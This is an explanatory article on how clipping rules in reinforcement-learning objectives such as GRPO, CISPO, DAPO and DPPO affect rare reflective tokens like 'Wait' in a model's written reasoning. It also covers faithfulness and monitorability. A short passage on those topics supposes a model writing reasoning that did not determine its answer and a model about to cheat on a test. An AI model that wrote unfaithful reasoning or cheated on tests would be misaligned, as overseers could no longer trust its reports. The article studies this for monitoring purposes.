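# How clipping rules in reinforcement learning affect self-correction in a model's written reasoning

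## How a language model is trained to reason, and where clipping enters

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Those written steps are its chain of thought. Suppose a shop sells pens at three for £2 and someone asks such a model for the price of twelve. It might write this (the example is invented):

> Twelve pens at £2 each cost 12 × £2 = £24. Wait, £2 buys three pens, not one. Twelve pens make four groups of three, and 4 × £2 = £8. The answer is £8.

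The model is heading for a wrong answer until it writes "Wait", then it identifies the mistake and redoes the calculation. Developers train models to reason this way largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a problem and a score for each attempt determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. Most training objectives in use include a clipping rule, which limits how much one batch of attempts can change the probability of any single word. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that a common form of this rule restricts words like "Wait" the most. If so, a rule meant to keep training stable might also change how often a model rechecks its work, whether rechecking fixes mistakes, and how much a person can learn from reading its reasoning.

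### Raising and lowering the probability of words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "so £24." the model in the example might give "The" a probability of 0.60 (as the start of "The answer is £24") and "Wait" a probability of 0.02, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. About one draw in fifty would then produce "Wait". A pivot token is a token at which the reasoning can change direction, and it usually has a low probability before it is drawn. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many have a real chance of being drawn.

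Because the draws are random, the same question yields different responses, and training makes use of the differences. To train the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step and sampled 16 responses to each. A program compared the final answer with the known one on mathematics problems and ran the code against test cases on programming problems. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the scoring in its simplest form, as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, but for R1-Zero, the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone, it set no requirements on the reasoning itself. Writing "Wait" therefore had no direct effect on the reward, and training could reinforce it only when it appeared in responses that scored well.

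The next step uses the scores to change the probabilities of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the family of algorithms that do this, called policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model being trained). For each token in a response, the algorithm uses calculus to find the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token more likely in its context. It then multiplies that direction by a score. A positive score makes the token more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero contributes no change.

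The score in question is the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a response did than some baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that DeepSeek later used for R1, the baseline is the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

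Suppose the model writes four responses to the pens question, and only the one above is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong response gets about −0.58. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) lists this among the limitations of GRPO.

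In the standard version of GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage. In the correct response, the "Wait", the comma after it and the mistaken "so £24" before it all receive +1.73. Nothing in a single response separates the correction from the error. They are separated only over many groups, as tokens that occur more often in good responses than in bad ones become more likely on balance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, can give each token its own advantage, but it needs a second network to estimate how well a response is going at each point. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network to save memory and computation.

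### Several updates from one batch

Generating responses is the slow part of training because, as Lambert notes, a reasoning model's answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. Developers therefore try to make more than one update from each batch of responses before generating the next. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common, but the Chinese company MiniMax made sixteen rounds of updates per batch when training its reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

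After the first of those updates, the remaining data come from an earlier version of the model. An update that uses such data is called off-policy. Updates can be off-policy even when each response is used only once. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them randomly into 16 smaller batches and trained on each batch once. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the responses.

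Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their method tracks how far the model has moved using the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the data. At the first update on a fresh batch, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1. If later updates raise the probability of "Wait" from 0.02 to 0.03 and that of "The" from 0.60 to 0.61, both tokens gain one percentage point, but the ratio is 1.5 for "Wait" and about 1.02 for "The".

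The ratio also acts as a weight. The current model would produce some of the old tokens more often than the earlier model did, and others less often. Multiplying each token's update by its ratio corrects for this difference.

Rare tokens can thus reach larger ratios, and *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that ratios are more widely spread among low-probability tokens. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), using older, further off-policy data changes the spread of the ratios and therefore which tokens survive clipping. The set of clipped tokens thus depends partly on the training schedule, which determines how old the data are.

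### What the clip does

PPO and GRPO both use a band around a ratio of 1. Schulman and colleagues suggested a band from 0.8 to 1.2. The band approximates a trust region, which is how far an update can move the model from the one that generated the data and still be considered safe.

The "Wait" in the correct response has an advantage of +1.73, so each update pushes its probability up as long as its ratio is at or below 1.2. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the clip sets the token's update to zero, which is called a masked update. In a wrong response, the advantage is negative and training pushes token probabilities down, so the clip masks an update when the ratio has fallen below 0.8. All other updates go through. For example, if the ratio of a token from a correct response has dropped to 0.7, the update still raises the token's probability, because the clip blocks only further movement in the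 direction the advantage favours.

A masked token keeps whatever probability it has gained. Its probability can still change, since all tokens share the model's parameters and updates for neighbouring tokens may affect it. The mask lasts no longer than the batch, because when the model generates new responses, its current version becomes the reference and all ratios return to 1. Masking a "Wait" therefore removes only that token's own contribution to the later updates from one batch. This loss may be trivial, or it may add up over thousands of batches, and the clipping rule alone does not determine which. With one update per batch, no contribution is lost. *DeepSeekMath* trained its model with one update per batch, so the clip in the objective it introduced had practically no effect.

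Experiments like those of Schulman and colleagues on seven simulated robotics tasks support having some limit. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO with a half-width of 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any clip or penalty the average was −0.39, although it would have been above zero without one of the tasks. The networks had only two layers of 64 units each, so it is unclear how much of the result carries over to language models. DeepSeek used a much looser limit in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, setting the half-width to 10. A token's probability could then grow elevenfold before the mask applied, and no fall could ever trigger it, because a ratio cannot drop below zero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value can cut off the gradients of a significant number of tokens, which it does not identify, and degrade performance, while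 a high value may make training unstable.

Masking tokens through clipping is easy to confuse with gradient-norm clipping and with cutting off long responses. Gradient-norm clipping acts on the whole update, after all tokens' contributions have been combined. If the total is too large, the algorithm shrinks everything by the same factor, so each token keeps its share. Masking removes the contributions of particular tokens, which, as *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* points out, can change the update's direction even when its overall size stays much the same. Cutting off long responses happens during generation, before any update. MiniMax, for instance, stopped a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was stuck in a loop. This prevents further text but does not remove the pivot tokens already generated.

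### The MiniMax-M1 claim

The argument about "Wait" began with the report MiniMax published in June 2025. In early experiments, its researchers had applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning, and the model did not develop long chains of thought as they had hoped. They ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time, and concluded that the clip was the main cause.

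According to *MiniMax-M1*, words associated with reflection, such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", often serve as forks in a line of reasoning, but the base model gave them low probabilities. During training they tended to reach high ratios, so they were "clipped out after the first on-policy update" and contributed nothing to the later off-policy updates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, did not help enough in MiniMax's setup, which used sixteen rounds of updates per batch. MiniMax's own method, CISPO, caps the ratio that multiplies each token's update but keeps the update itself, even for tokens with very high ratios that PPO or GRPO might mask.

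According to this explanation, the words are rare, so their ratios rise, the clip removes them, and without them the model does not learn to reason at length. The report's evidence is mostly about the first and last of these steps. The report gives no counts of how often the clip removed each word. The published comparison of CISPO with GRPO and DAPO measures accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, and it uses a different base model from the one in which the team first noticed the problem.

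That first model was also unusual in that most of its layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, and MiniMax wrote that the clipping problem was particularly pronounced in this architecture. The software that generated the model's responses and the software that trained it also computed noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, until the team raised the precision of the output layer. Smaller conventional models did not have this discrepancy. Lambert explains that if the training code takes its "old" probabilities directly from the generating software, such a mismatch moves the ratios away from 1 before the model has learned anything, so the clip acts on noise as well as on learning. Nobody has shown that this happened in MiniMax's early runs, but the possibility is a reason to hesitate before extending the observation to other models.

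The claim still spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey revised after the MiniMax report, says that GRPO suppresses pivots such as "Wait" and "Recheck" whenever long reasoning is combined with repeated off-policy updates. Lambert is more cautious, writing that dropping tokens *can* keep a model from learning rare but important steps, and that methods like CISPO may matter most for very large models and help less in small academic experiments.

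### More "Wait" and better correction

Even if the MiniMax account is right and a change of clipping rule makes a model write "Wait" more often, the model may not correct more of its errors, and its text may not be a better guide to how it reached the answer. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one of these changes for evidence of another.

The simplest thing to measure is how often repair markers appear. These are words or phrases, such as "wait", "no" and "actually", that signal a correction of what came just before, and a program can count them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 often uses "wait" or "alternatively" when it reconsiders earlier content, so the counts are informative, but they also depend on other uses of the words and on the length of the response. DeepSeek tracked ten reflective words over the training of R1-Zero and saw their count rise five- to sevenfold,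 with "wait" spiking after step 8,000. The list included "but" and "however", which have many uses besides reflection. The team had also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, after which responses became much longer, and longer texts contain more of most words.

Self-correction is the ability to find and fix one's own errors, and a model can use phrases that suggest it without correcting anything. It might write "Wait, let me check that", work out 12 × 2 = 24 again and answer £24. Models also correct errors without marking the change, for example by giving £24, then working from four groups of three and ending at £8. To measure self-correction, a researcher has to know where the errors were and how many of them carried through to the final answer.

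The written reasoning may also not reflect what produced the answer. A model might reach £8 because the prompt contained a hint, and still write out a mistake and its correction in the style that training had rewarded. The correction would be real arithmetic but would have played no part in the result. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A chain of thought with low faithfulness can still be useful for monitoring, since it may omit most of what determined an answer but include a sentence showing that the model is about to cheat on a test.

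## What the equations say each clipping rule does to a rare token

The training algorithms' equations are enough to check most of MiniMax's explanation for the loss of words like "Wait". Rare tokens do reach the clipping bounds sooner than common ones, and under GRPO the mask then slows the growth of their probability. But the mask also slows its decline, so the clipping rule alone does not determine whether a model ends up writing "Wait" more often.

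### One formula for all the methods

Each update adds up a contribution from every token in the batch. As Xu (2025) explains in a blog post on CISPO, the number that multiplies each contribution determines which tokens really move the model. Splitting that number into its parts gives one formula for all the methods:

update = sum over all tokens of (mask × weight × advantage × gradient of the token's log probability)

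The gradient of the log probability is the direction that makes the token more likely. The mask is 1 if the token counts toward the update and 0 otherwise, and the weight scales the token's contribution.

In PPO and GRPO, the mask follows from how the objective is written. For each token, the algorithm maximises the smaller of two products. The first is the ratio times the advantage, and the second is the same product with the ratio held inside the band. The "Wait" in the correct pens response has an advantage of +1.73. At a ratio of 1.1, both products are 1.90, and a small change in the parameters changes them, so the token contributes. At a ratio of 1.5, the first product is 2.60, but the second stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The smaller product is now a constant that small parameter changes don't affect, so its gradient is zero and the token drops out. Inside the band, the gradient of the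 ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log probability, so the ratio is the weight. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for GRPO.

CISPO instead multiplies the capped ratio by the advantage and the log probability. The software treats the capped ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. The log probability still has a slope when the cap applies, so the token still contributes to the gradient.

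| Method | When the mask is 0 | Weight otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Positive advantage and ratio above 1.2, or negative advantage and ratio below 0.8 | The ratio |
| DAPO | The same, with an upper bound of 1.28 | The ratio |
| CISPO | Never | The ratio, up to a cap |
| GSPO | Positive advantage and whole-response ratio above 1.0004, or negative advantage and whole-response ratio below 0.9997 | The whole-response ratio |
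| SAPO | Never | The ratio times a gate that is 1 at a ratio of 1 and fades on either side |
| DPPO | The token's probability has changed by more than a threshold, in the direction the advantage favours | The ratio |

The bounds are typical settings, and developers change them. MiniMax's formula for CISPO also has a lower bound on the weight, but *MiniMax-M1* explains that the team set it too loosely to have any effect and tuned only the cap.

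Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) that the reward is given for the whole response, so the correction for old data should apply to the whole response too. GSPO therefore replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean. A mean over thousands of tokens changes very little, so the band is narrow. Suppose "Wait" has tripled in probability and every other token in a correct response has a ratio of exactly 1. If the response has 1,000 tokens, the mean is about 1.0011, and GSPO masks all of them. If it has 10,000 tokens, the mean is about 1.0001, and every token, including "Wait", has a weight of about 1. GSPO has no mask that singles out rare tokens, but in a short response one rare token can cause all the others to be masked.

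SAPO, from the same team, replaces the mask with a gate that gradually reduces a token's weight as its ratio moves away from 1. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the gate as 4s(1 − s), where s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−τ(ratio − 1))) and τ sets how fast the gate closes. With τ = 1, a token at a ratio of 1.35 keeps 97% of its weight, one at 3 keeps 42%, and one at 10 keeps about 0.05%. With τ = 10, the token at 1.35 keeps only 11%. Depending on τ, a soft gate can therefore treat a "Wait" whose probability has risen moderately almost as CISPO does or almost as GRPO does. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes other curves for the gate that also leave the update unchanged at a ratio of 1 and nearly remove it at extreme ratios.

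DPPO keeps a mask but bases it on the change in probability. Qi, Zhou and colleagues designed it because of how ratios behave for rare tokens (*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The formula doesn't show how the token terms are averaged. The original GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a 1,500-token response counts a third as much as one in a 500-token response. DAPO and CISPO pool the tokens of the whole group and count them equally. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 500-token response with an advantage of 1 and a 1,500-token response with an advantage of 0.5. Under pooling, the longer response has more influence on the update (0.375 against 0.25) despite its lower advantage. Longer responses contain more of most words, so the choice of average could by itself change how fast "Wait" spreads. MiniMax also combined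 CISPO with a length penalty and a prompt filter, both taken from DAPO. Comparing MiniMax's CISPO runs with the original GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

### The four combinations of advantage and ratio

A token's advantage is positive or negative, and its probability has risen or fallen since the model generated the batch. GRPO treats the four combinations as follows.

| | Probability has risen (ratio above 1) | Probability has fallen (ratio below 1) |
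|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | Pushes it further up; masked above 1.2 | Pushes it back up; never masked; weight below 1 |
| **Negative advantage** | Pushes it back down; never masked; weight has no upper limit | Pushes it further down; masked below 0.8 |

Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* that GRPO sets no upper limit on how hard it pushes down a token in a wrong response. Suppose earlier updates have raised the probability of a "Wait" from 0.02 to 0.10, and the next minibatch contains that word in a wrong response. Its ratio is 5, so GRPO pushes it down five times as hard as it would have at the start of the batch. Only a token that started below 0.2 can reach a ratio of 5, so this risk falls mainly on rare words that have just become more likely. Liu and Chen add that GRPO's shared advantage makes the problem worse, because it also pushes down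 the sound steps in a failed response.

Their remedy is to mask any token whose ratio is outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, whatever its advantage. An older remedy, dual-clip PPO, removes the downward push only when the ratio exceeds a higher limit, commonly 3. CISPO's cap also limits the downward push, because MiniMax's formula applies it to tokens with either sign of advantage. However, *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists CISPO's upper cap only for positive advantages, and under that version the downward push would again have no limit.

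Wang, Liu and colleagues object to the weight in a different cell of the table, the one for tokens in correct responses whose probability has fallen. A token that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of one ninth, although it arguably needs the strongest push. Their method, ASPO, uses the reciprocal of the ratio as the weight in correct responses, so the same token would get a weight of 9 before a separate cap applies. CISPO leaves the weight at one ninth because its cap doesn't affect ratios below 1. A rare word that training has pushed down too far therefore recovers slowly under both GRPO and CISPO.

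### Why rare tokens reach the bounds first

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If one token's logit rises by *d* while all the others stay fixed, a token with an old probability of *p* has the ratio:

ratio = e^d ÷ (1 − p + p × e^d)

For a rare token, *p* is close to 0 and the denominator is close to 1, so the ratio is close to e^d, whereas a very common token has a nearly equal numerator and denominator and a ratio near 1. With *d* = 0.3, the ratio is about 1.35 for a token at 0.01, 1.15 for one at 0.50, and 1.03 for one at 0.90. This logit shift takes every token with a probability below about 0.36 past GRPO's upper bound. DAPO's bound of 1.28 lowers that threshold to about 0.16, so moderately uncommon tokens stay within the bound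 but the rarest still exceed it.

A token whose probability starts above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, can never cross the upper bound, because growing by a factor of 1.2 would take its probability above 1. Any token can cross the lower bound, but rare tokens reach it first, as they do the upper bound. If the logit falls by 0.3, the ratio is about 0.74 for a token that started at a probability of 0.01 and 0.97 for one that started at 0.90.

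The example understates the contrast because it moves both logits by the same amount. Gao and colleagues show mathematically that an update to a token pushes its own logit in proportion to 1 − *p*. With equal advantages and weights, a token with probability 0.01 therefore gets about ten times the push of one with probability 0.90. The same change in logit also changes the rarer token's ratio more.

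Qi and colleagues conclude from this behaviour that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. In one of their examples, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so GRPO masks any update that would raise the probability further, although it has risen by only about one percentage point. In the other example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. This is a drop of 19 percentage points, but the ratio is about 0.81, just above the lower bound, so GRPO keeps pushing the probability down at 81% of the initial strength.

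The theory behind trust regions limits total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the vocabulary. This equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1, and PPO in effect estimates that average from the one token the model drew. Computing total variation in full takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO compares only the drawn token's old and new probabilities. With an illustrative threshold of 0.1, DPPO would let the first token keep rising and would mask the second. A "Wait" at 0.02 could rise to 0.12 within one batch, compared with 0.024 under GRPO. A token at 0.5 would stop at 0.6 under either rule.

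The case for letting rare tokens through is weaker in long responses than these single-token examples suggest. If the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 at every position of a 10,000-token response, the expected number of occurrences rises from 1 to 100, so the response changes greatly even though the probabilities at each position change little. One form of Qi and colleagues' own guarantee of improvement accounts for this by summing the total variation over all the tokens of the response, whereas DPPO's mask is applied to each token separately.

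Yang and colleagues keep a bound on the ratio but widen it as the token's old probability, p, falls. Their upper bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(1 + 4ε ÷ p), with a maximum of 10. If ε is 0.2, a token's probability can grow in one batch by a factor of up to 1.19 if it starts at 0.90, and up to 5 if it starts at 0.01.

### The clip limits speed more than destination

All ratios return to 1 with each new batch, so a bound of 1.2 limits how much a token's probability can grow per batch but not how high it can eventually rise. In an idealised case where the probability grows by the full bound in every batch, rising from 0.001 to 0.1 would take 26 batches with a bound of 1.2, 19 with DAPO's 1.28, and two with DeepSeek's half-width of 10 for R1. For comparison, R1-Zero had gone through about 500 batches of responses by step 8,000, after which its use of "wait" spiked.

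Real growth can be faster than this. The algorithm checks the ratio before updating, so a token at 1.19 can overshoot and end the step at 1.5. Updates for other tokens also change a masked token's probability. Gao and colleagues' derivation shows that when training pushes down a token in a wrong response, the logits of all the alternatives rise, including "Wait". They treat this spread as a source of instability, so they make SAPO's gate close faster for negative advantages.

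A rare token's probability can also grow much more slowly, because training reinforces only tokens the model has written, and a token with probability 0.001 appears only about once in a thousand chances. For a token that rare, infrequent sampling may limit growth more than the clip does.

When several tokens compete, limiting how fast their probabilities can change can also affect the outcome. Over two batches, the largest allowed increases would take "The" from 0.60 to 0.86 but "Wait" only from 0.02 to about 0.03. If the common continuation takes nearly all the probability first, the model may stop writing "Wait" at such points, and later batches would then contain no evidence that it helps. The equations permit this but don't determine how often it happens.

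### No effect when the data are fresh

If every update uses newly generated responses, every ratio is exactly 1. The masks in the first table and the weights are then all 1, and SAPO's gate is fully open. The methods make the same update, apart from differences in averaging, so a cap or a mask cannot change how often the model writes "Wait".

The rules begin to differ at the second update on a batch. Zheng and colleagues split each batch of responses into four minibatches, so the first of every four updates is the same under any rule. Suppose a "Wait" in a correct response leaves the band after the first of MiniMax's sixteen rounds and stays outside it. GRPO then uses one of the token's sixteen possible contributions, and CISPO uses all sixteen. When developers use each response only once, the token has one possible contribution, and GRPO masks it only if updates from other responses have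 already pushed the token's probability past the bound.

Gao and colleagues collected ratios for more than a billion tokens and found them tightly concentrated around 1, even though the tokens came from off-policy minibatches. The token-level rules therefore make nearly the same update for the great majority of tokens.

### What sets the direction of the push

Whether training makes "Wait" more or less common depends first on the rewards. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out the total push that GRPO gives to any feature of a response, such as the presence of a certain word. They leave clipping out of the calculation. For a group of *G* responses of which *n* are correct:

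push = √(n × (G − n)) × (share of correct responses with the feature − share of wrong responses with the feature)

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both correct and wrong responses, so the sign depends only on whether the feature is more common among the correct ones.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question. Four contain "Wait" once, and three of those are right. One of the other four is right. Half the responses are correct, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The four occurrences of "Wait" receive +1, +1, +1 and −1, a net push of +2. The formula gives the same result, 4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 2.

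A word can become more likely even if most responses containing it are wrong. On a harder question, suppose only one response in eight is right and it contains "Wait", as do three of the seven wrong ones. Three quarters of the responses with "Wait" fail, but the net push is about +1.5 because the one correct response contains the word and fewer than half of the wrong ones do. Responses are compared only with others to the same question, so if models write "Wait" more on hard questions, where they often fail, that alone does not count against the word.

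Clipping matters if earlier minibatches have already changed the word's probability. In the example with four correct responses out of eight, if each "Wait" now has a ratio of 1.3, GRPO masks the three positive updates because 1.3 is above the bound, but it keeps the negative one with a weight of 1.3. The net push is −1.3, so this update makes "Wait" less likely even though it appears mostly in correct responses. CISPO keeps all four updates, and with a cap of 1.28, the net push is 3 × 1.28 − 1.28, or about +2.6.

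In the opposite case, three of the four responses that contain "Wait" are wrong, compared with one of the four without it. The net push on "Wait" is −2 at the start of the batch. Once earlier minibatches have lowered the ratio to 0.7, GRPO masks the three negative updates and keeps the positive one, so the net push becomes +0.7. CISPO has no lower bound on the weight, so it keeps all four updates at a weight of 0.7, and the net push is −1.4.

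| Net push on "Wait" | Goes with success, ratio 1.3 | Goes with failure, ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same responses at a ratio of 1 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| GRPO | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| DAPO (bounds 0.8 and 1.28) | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| CISPO (cap 1.28) | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| SAPO (τ = 1) | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Liu and Chen's method | 0 | 0 |

DPPO would behave much like CISPO here, because a rise in the probability of "Wait" from 0.02 to 0.026 is small in absolute terms. All these calculations assume that the four occurrences share the same context, but each has its own probability and ratio, and the updates only partly reinforce one another.

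GRPO's reversed push lasts only while the ratio is outside the band. Once the ratio is back inside, the positive updates count again. At the next batch, the ratio returns to 1 and the net push returns to +2, so "Wait" still becomes more common over many batches, but in smaller steps. The mask slows changes in a token's probability in either direction. CISPO removes the mask, so a word associated with success spreads faster and a word associated with failure disappears faster. Neither the mask nor the weight depends on what a token means, so a rare typo that appears in correct responses gets the same treatment as "Wait".

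The clipping rules treat rises and falls in a token's probability slightly differently. Under GRPO, a token that falls by the full bound in one batch and rises by the full bound in the next ends at 0.8 × 1.2, or 96% of its starting probability. Under DAPO, it ends at 102%. CISPO gives more weight to tokens that have risen than to tokens that have fallen, so the table shows +2.6 in one column and −1.4 in the other. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a related pattern in GRPO, where the ratios amplify learning from correct responses more than the suppression of wrong ones. These asymmetries could favour words that are already rising, but they apply to any rare token, reflective or not.

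Abdulsalam and colleagues provide some support for the idea that the contrast between right and wrong answers drives the selection. They trained a small model on a puzzle in which it rewrites strings of letters. A program can check every step, but the reward depends only on the format and the final symbol. GRPO produced few invalid shortcuts, while a method that imitates the model's own successful attempts produced many, because it also copied bad steps that happened to occur in those attempts. The study did not vary the clipping rule, and its strings of letters contain nothing like a repair marker.

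The contrast identifies what is correlated with success, not necessarily what causes it. If careful responses tend to contain "Wait" even where the word leads to no correction, training reinforces those occurrences along with the useful ones. Keeping more of the updates speeds up the reinforcement of both.

### The cost of capping the weight

CISPO keeps a rare token's update, but often at a small fraction of its uncapped size. In Qi and colleagues' example, a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01. In a million positions, the old model would write the token about 100 times and the current model about 10,000 times. For the old data to represent the current model, each of the 100 examples has to count 100 times. With a cap of 1.28, each counts 1.28 times, so together they stand for 128 occurrences instead of 10,000.

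The cap therefore biases the gradient, so the update differs from the one that fresh responses would give, however many batches are averaged. *MiniMax-M1* calls the gradient "slightly biased". The bias is greatest for tokens with the highest ratios, which are mostly rare ones. Qi and colleagues argue that capping can therefore do as much harm as clipping. In their experiments, runs with capped weights collapsed earlier than runs with uncapped ones. They hypothesize that the lost signal from rare tokens caused this, but the comparison does not separate that loss from the cap's other effects.

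The purpose of a cap is to make updates less noisy, though it also introduces some bias. Without one, a single token with a ratio of 100 influences the update as much as a hundred ordinary tokens, even though its advantage reflects only whether the whole response turned out well. Yang and colleagues give the general result that reweighting old data keeps the average correct but can greatly increase the variance when some ratios are large. DPPO accepts more noise for rare tokens to avoid the bias, leaving their weights uncapped until the change in probability reaches the threshold.

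GRPO's gradient is also biased, and the bias depends on the sign of the advantage. For the token with a ratio of 100, GRPO uses a weight of 0 if the response was correct and 100 if it was wrong, while CISPO uses 1.28 in both cases. Among tokens with the same ratio, CISPO's cap shrinks the updates for and against a word equally, so the direction of the combined update stays the same, whereas GRPO's mask can reverse it.

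The cap also limits only the size of each contribution, not the number of them. In MiniMax's sixteen rounds, a "Wait" whose ratio rose past 1.28 after the first round and stayed there would receive one contribution at a weight of 1 and fifteen at 1.28. That is about twenty times its total under GRPO, and no rule would stop its probability from moving further. MiniMax describes CISPO as abandoning the trust region, and Qi and colleagues criticise it for that. The danger may be greater when a token's probability is falling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse of training runs mostly to responses with negative advantages and low ratios. Under those conditions, GRPO's lower bound masks a token, while CISPO continues to push its probability down.

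## Counts of which tokens are clipped during training

MiniMax named four reflective words whose updates clipping supposedly removed, but it published no counts. Other teams have since recorded which tokens lose their updates. "Wait" appears in some of their records, as do "the", the digit 1 and the plus sign. The teams mostly published rankings rather than how often each token was clipped.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the tokens clipped most often, as part of a comparison of training techniques at Alibaba. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a word cloud of clipped tokens from training a model at Nvidia to give shorter answers. Qi and colleagues, who designed DPPO, list clipped tokens separately for good and bad responses, and Yang and colleagues track the overall share of clipped tokens. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement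 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the ratios move for different kinds of words. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies clipping in a model that answers questions about videos.

| Source | Model and training data | Clip bounds | When | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 models (4B and 8B), mathematics | Upper bound 1.20 or 1.28 | Not stated for the ranking | The 20 tokens clipped most often |
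| Liu, Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B, mathematics | Equal distances above and below 1 | During training | Word cloud of tokens above the upper bound |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO mathematics problems | 0.8 and 1.28 | Step 50 | The 50 tokens clipped most often at each bound |
| Yang and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 models (1.5B to 14B), mathematics | Those of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO | Throughout training | Share of all tokens clipped |
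| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3 base model, mathematics | None (mask based on change in probability) | During training | Average distance of the ratio from 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B, 2,400 video questions | Equal distances above and below 1 | Throughout training | Share of content words among clipped tokens |

### Connectives, function words and overall rates

Liu, Liu and colleagues found that with an upper bound of 1.20, the clipped tokens were mostly connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a sentence and take the reasoning in a new direction. With a bound of 1.28, far fewer tokens were clipped, and the most common were "is", "the" and the comma. The researchers conclude that the higher bound lets a model explore more ways of structuring an argument.

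"The" can move up the ranking without losing more updates than before, for example if clips on connectives fall by 90% and clips on "the" fall by 50%. The change in ranking still suggests that many connectives had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28, because the higher bound lets those tokens through. MiniMax's sixteen rounds of updates per batch may have pushed ratios well past 1.28, which could be why DAPO's bound did not help enough there.

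Some function words may be clipped because of noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues link the clipping of these words to fluctuations between the probabilities used for sampling and those used for training. Their model generated 1,024 responses at a time, eight for each of 128 questions, and their batch size was also 1,024. If each batch was used for only one update, this mismatch in probabilities would be the only source of clipping. Qi and colleagues plotted the mismatch for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that, even with identical parameters for sampling and training, the ratio between the two probabilities varied widely for improbable tokens.

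Nvidia's team worked with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's responses. The clip removed about 1% of its tokens. The word cloud of tokens above the upper bound consists largely of transition words, including "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "thus" and "also". Responses over a length limit scored zero, so these clips would have come mainly from correct, short responses. In those responses, the clip limited increases in the probability of "Wait", even though training as a whole was making the model write less.

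A word cloud sizes each word by its raw count, and models of this family write "wait" often. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They found an average of 106 "thinking tokens" per response, of which 37% were "wait". The others included words such as "hmm" and "however". Frequency alone would therefore make "Wait" somewhat prominent in the cloud. It would make "the" even more prominent, but programs that draw word clouds commonly leave out such words.

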